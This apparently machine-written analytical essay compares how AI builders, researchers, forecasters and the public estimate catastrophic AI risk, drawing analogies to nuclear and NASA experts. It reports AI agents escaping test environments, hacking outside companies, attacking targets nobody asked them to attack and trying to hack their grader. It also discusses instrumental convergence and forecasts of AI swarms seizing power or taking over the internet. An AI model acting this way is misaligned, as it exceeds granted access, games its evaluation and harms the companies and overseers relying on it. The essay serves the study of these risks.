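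The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents held a mixture of views. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a researcher can think that a risk deserves attention and also that some people exaggerate it.

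Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

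Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about AI safety, and the sample included safety researchers, who know the field's terms from their jobs. In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology. The texts had no clear effect on opinions, so brief exposure to the arguments doesn't seem to be enough to change them. However, five minutes of reading is very different from years in the field, and only 87 people got past that stage of the survey.

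In the Swedish nuclear plants, employees who knew more about radiation felt safer at work. People more familiar with AI safety research tend to be more concerned, perhaps because that research is largely about how things could go wrong. In Field's survey, the more concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning methods. So people who know more about AI may see more or less risk, depending on which kind of knowledge a survey measures.

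### Researchers in universities and companies

Toxicologists in industry were much less likely than those in universities to accept that animal carcinogens also cause cancer in people. Surveys of AI researchers have not found a clear difference of this kind between industry and universities.

In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9% against 7%), so they weren't less concerned about every risk. University and company researchers did not differ significantly on whether most people understand the potential risks. Agreeing that the public worries too much is an indirect measure of perceived risk, because it depends on how worried the researcher thinks the public is.

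AI Impacts compared industry and academia more directly in its 2023 survey. The median respondent in each group put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, so at least half of the industry respondents did not consider the risk negligible. Because the result gives only a minimum for each median, it doesn't show which group's estimate was higher.

Each of the two groups has the higher average on some of Field's questions. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

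| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Industry staff appear slightly less worried than academics on the first two statements and slightly more worried on the last two. They made up about 16% of the sample, at most 18 people, so chance could easily produce differences this small. The safety researchers differ markedly from both groups, even though there were only about ten of them. They are protectors in Sjöberg's sense, and most came from a fellowship programme on AI safety, so they had probably chosen the subject because they were already concerned.

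These results don't separate out staff at frontier AI companies. "Industry" also includes engineers at banks, and AI Impacts' researchers think their 2024 sample had too few people from frontier companies, which have published less and less at the venues the survey drew on.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, slightly lower than the 70% from the median superforecaster, a generalist with no special connection to AI.

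Someone could think an event that kills 50 people, about as many as the crash of a small airliner, is very likely and still think extinction very unlikely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That is lower than AI Impacts' medians, which also cover permanent disempowerment and, in the main question, have no end date.

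Portfolio reports that in 71% of forecasts by the institute's panel, the public expected less AI progress than experts did. People who expect AI to remain fairly weak have less reason to fear losing control of it, so on this risk the public's lower expectations could partly offset its greater worry.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates from 272 experts in academia, industry, government and civil society. IDM reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or severe damage to democracy. The panel also combined people who develop AI with people who work on policy, so its overall estimates are not evidence of what developers think.

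### Staff of frontier companies

The largest public statement by frontier company staff is an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories that day, all of whom worked at companies building frontier models. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that by the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives.

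The signatories asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates this request. The request was for the ability to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, so someone could sign the letter without wanting a slowdown now.

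The letter shows that concern inside the companies about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few dissidents. More than a thousand practitioners said under their own names that the world might need to restrain their work. This is stronger evidence of widespread concern than the biologists' warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, which had 11 and 38 signatories respectively.

The letter doesn't show what share of staff were concerned. Its 1,200 signatures would represent 20% of eligible staff if the companies employed 6,000 people who could have signed, but 2% if they employed 60,000. People who didn't sign may have thought the risk was small, found the letter too weak, or never seen it. Signatories also didn't give a probability, so the letter can't be compared with AI Impacts' results or with polls of the public.

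Timing and employers could also have affected the number of signatures. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI's staff therefore needed less courage to sign than it might seem, because they were agreeing with their employer.

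Individual employees have sometimes estimated the risk numerically. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His job is to look for such dangers, so he may not be typical of his colleagues.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, thought many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. International Business Times quotes him in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one departing employee's impression, but if he is right, even an average for all staff at frontier AI companies would hide a large difference between employers.

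### The direction of each gap

The table lists the main comparisons. "Lower" means that the first group saw less risk than the comparison group.

| Group | Question | Comparison group | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI experts (Pew, in Portfolio) | Will AI have a positive effect on the country? | US adults | Experts more positive, 56% to 17%; risk not separated from benefit |
| AI experts (*AI & Society* study) | How risky are 71 scenarios? | Public | Lower |
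| AI researchers, mostly academic (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Do the risks outweigh the benefits? | UK public | Fewer say yes, 9% to 28%; benefits may explain it |
| The same researchers | Which harms could AI cause? | UK public | Same top three |
| Company researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Does the public worry too much about AI risks? | Other researchers | More agree, which suggests lower |
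| Industry researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Academic researchers | Unclear; both medians at least 5% |
| Industry staff (Field) | Are catastrophic risks overstated? | Academics | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Safety researchers (Field) | Are catastrophic risks overstated? | Academics | Much higher |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Will AI cause a major harmful event by 2050? | Superforecasters | Slightly lower, 62% to 70% |
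| Frontier company staff (open letter) | Should governments develop tools to pace AI? | None | Unknown |

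## How far the pattern applies to people who build frontier AI

No survey appears to have compared frontier AI staff's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe with those of the public or outside experts. For now, the best way to judge whether these staff are likely to underrate the danger is to check which conditions associated with low estimates in other fields also hold at their companies. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and so had to describe its risks, finances and governance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic may not be typical, because its founders set it up partly out of concern about AI.

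### Promoters who manage the risk themselves

Frontier companies build AI and sell it, so they are promoters in Sjöberg's sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. But these companies also employ protectors, such as researchers who look for ways a model could deceive people. People within a company may therefore disagree, much as safety researchers and industry staff did in Field's survey.

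Sjöberg found that experts give especially low ratings to risks they manage. Frontier AI companies have much of the responsibility for managing the risks of their own models. A nuclear operator needs a regulator's licence to start a reactor, whereas Anthropic regularly decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate.

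Managing the risk has not reassured Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But his job is to protect people from the risk as well as to manage it.

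No single company manages the whole risk from frontier AI. Anthropic also warned investors that other companies might not adopt similar safeguards. An employee could believe that her own company's models will almost certainly never cause a catastrophe but that some other company's probably will, like the reactor engineer who trusts her own plant but expects an accident at one of 400 others.

### A short record of changing systems

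AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so its builders have a clean record in that sense. But their systems change much faster than reactors do, so the safety record of a model from 2022 is poor evidence about one from 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

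Suppose a company has released ten leading models without a catastrophe. Even if all ten were equally dangerous, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 26% per release, because at that risk there is still about a 5% chance that all ten releases go safely ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the newest model is so different that only its own record counts, the upper bound rises to 95%. A builder who feels safe because nothing terrible has happened therefore has very little evidence of safety.

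Human extinction also has no precedent. Reactor engineers can study Chernobyl, but nobody could study a disaster that left no survivors. Anyone who checks the historical record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk had been large or small.

Builders do get feedback from smaller failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how, in OpenAI's case, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them.

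To cause a catastrophe, AI agents would have to pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave them, get past the safeguards, gain enough power to do enormous damage, and withstand attempts to stop them. These incidents are good evidence that the first two can happen, but weak evidence about the other two, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast of what AI could do, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

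OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, whereas NASA kept flying the shuttle after finding damaged seals. Pausing is a better response to a near miss, but it came after the first widely reported incidents, and staff may react less to later ones.

### Confidence in control

Company leaders seem less confident in their present safeguards than Fouchier was in his. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Amodei still thinks the risk is controllable. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used that time for alignment work.

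People who expect to keep control of AI may be more willing to build it. In Field's survey, respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 out of 5 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who never wanted AGI gave 1.8. But people who want to build a technology may also prefer to believe they can control it.

Builders can also be confident in their own company without being confident about AI. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company believed that if it didn't get there first, someone less careful would. He called this a "hubristic gamble".

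This belief need not lower anyone's estimate of the total risk. Suppose an employee puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if her company stays in the race and 25% if it drops out. She thinks that AI is extremely dangerous and that her job makes the world safer. But she may overrate her company, just as many drivers overrate their skill. If the staff of five companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least four groups are wrong.

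### Financial interest

The financial stakes are large. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and estimates of the company's value reached $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that this value depends on the continued spread of a technology that its developers admit could cause worldwide harm. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz.

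Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of money on its decisions. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. But the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees can vote as a class only on limited matters, so a worried researcher has little formal say over whether to release a model.

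A financial interest could also lead companies to exaggerate the danger. Fortune reports that sceptics think such warnings help AI companies make their products seem all-powerful. Some critics of Amodei's proposals say the new rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

Warnings to investors are also hard to interpret, because companies have a legal reason to list every danger, since investors may sue over an omission, and a commercial reason not to frighten buyers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Given these incentives, the length is a poor guide to what Anthropic's staff believe. Mowshowitz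 thinks the company still played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly.

### People who join because they are worried

Unlike people who fear reactors, who tend to stay out of nuclear plants, people who fear AI may join an AI company to make the technology safer. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a rival that would focus on safety. *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek news article from newmoney, reports that they told investors this mission helps them attract talented staff.

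Worried people also move between companies. When the founders left OpenAI, they probably lowered the average estimate of risk there and raised it elsewhere in the industry. Coxon left the industry, which removed a high estimate from it. Both companies have lost other prominent staff over safety in recent years, but without a count of who joined, moved and left, we can't tell whether the industry is becoming more or less worried.

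Even if worried people join a company and raise its average level of concern, the people who decide on releases may remain optimistic. The table gives an invented example in which a company starts with 1,000 staff and then hires 200 more people who want to make AI safer.

| Group | Typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe | Staff before | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined to make AI safer | 20% | 200 | 400 |
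| Other staff | 4% | 790 | 790 |
| Decide on releases | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| Company average | | 7.2% | 9.3% |

The average rises by about two percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind and the same ten people still make the decisions. If everyone gives the typical answer for their group, the median is 4% both times. A survey could make this company look either more or less worried than outsiders, depending on which average it used, and readers couldn't tell from either figure what the ten decision-makers think.

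Ordinary promotion could make the decision-makers a more optimistic group. A researcher who thinks the next model is too dangerous may choose a job testing it rather than one selling it, and investors may prefer to fund leaders who are keen to grow their companies. But no survey shows that decision-makers at frontier companies are more optimistic than their staff, and some of these leaders have publicly said the danger is serious.

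### What company leaders say about the danger

In his January essay, Amodei called a disaster plausible but not inevitable and warned that AI itself might seize power, according to Semafor. He criticised both "doomerism" and people who dismiss the risks. By September he had become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents.

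So Amodei's concern grew with experience, whereas habituation would have reduced it. He also promotes AI out of conviction. He expects it to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Like many surveyed researchers, he still seems to fear AI despite his hopes for it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed Amodei's plan and that Musk proposed no policy. Senior researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had already signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

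These statements are very different from NASA managers' assurances about the shuttle, but they are still weak evidence of what leaders will do. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean allowing enough time for safeguards and outside checks, not halting training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A leader can sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous and that her own next release is safe enough.

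Coxon said that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. If he is right, their public statements understate the risk they perceive. He is one former employee, though, and he may have talked mostly to people who shared his concerns.

### The case for discounting reassurances

A company's assurance that its model is safe is weak evidence if the company would probably have said the same about a dangerous one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it weren't. The company's assurance should then lower our estimate of the risk only from 10% to about 8%. If an independent evaluator would pass 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass from that evaluator alone should lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%.

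Staff may honestly miss a danger because they trust their colleagues, have seen many releases go well, and would find it painful to stop. They also face competitors who may release first. O'Donovan and colleagues argue more generally for being sceptical of people who assess a technology they have a financial or political stake in.

Amodei concedes part of this point by proposing embedded evaluators. These outsiders would verify that companies follow their safety practices and help assess the models, which would be less necessary if companies' own assurances were enough.

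### The case against discounting them

Builders know things that outsiders don't, such as how a model behaves before its release, which safeguards fail, and how often. If an engineer says that a model refused dangerous requests in 9,990 of 10,000 tests, we should check the tests rather than reduce her figure because of who pays her. An outsider who ignores her results may estimate the risk less accurately than she does.

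The pattern from other fields may also be reversed here. Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's warning are not what we would expect from people with a financial interest in being reassuring. Promotion could explain some dramatic talk about powerful AI, but it hardly explains why an employee would say that his company has no plan for controlling it. If people are this frank about bad news, their good news may also deserve more trust.

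Outside critics are not neutral either. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, and some of them depend on the subject for their careers. Anyone who discounts builders' estimates for these reasons should judge critics' estimates by the same standard.

The case for discounting builders' judgments is stronger for general assurances that a catastrophe won't happen, because builders have no record to test them against. It is much weaker for claims outsiders can check, such as how often a safeguard fails. Neither argument is a good reason to dismiss a builder's warning.

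### A direction but no correction factor

If the pattern holds for AI, risk estimates should be lowest among people who develop and release it, when they judge the chance that their own company's systems will cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. If their estimates are wrong, they are more likely to be too low than too high. This prediction is weaker for whole companies, because people worried about the risk also join them, and weaker still for safety researchers, who may give higher estimates than outsiders do.

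We can't use the evidence from other fields to work out how much to raise an AI builder's estimate of risk. Most surveys compared practitioners' estimates with other people's rather than with the true risk. The few checks against outcomes gave different results. Rasmussen's team put the rate of core melts at about a third of the observed rate, while Turkish pilots rated risks lower than trainees did and ranked them more accurately.

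Suppose an AI builder puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. If we treat her like the pilots, we might leave her estimate alone. If we multiply the odds by three, as the reactor record might suggest, the chance becomes about 3%. If we multiply them by 1,000, the gap between the estimates of NASA's managers and its engineers, it becomes about 91%. To choose among these corrections, we would need to know how wrong AI builders have been about catastrophes, but there have been none to compare with their estimates.
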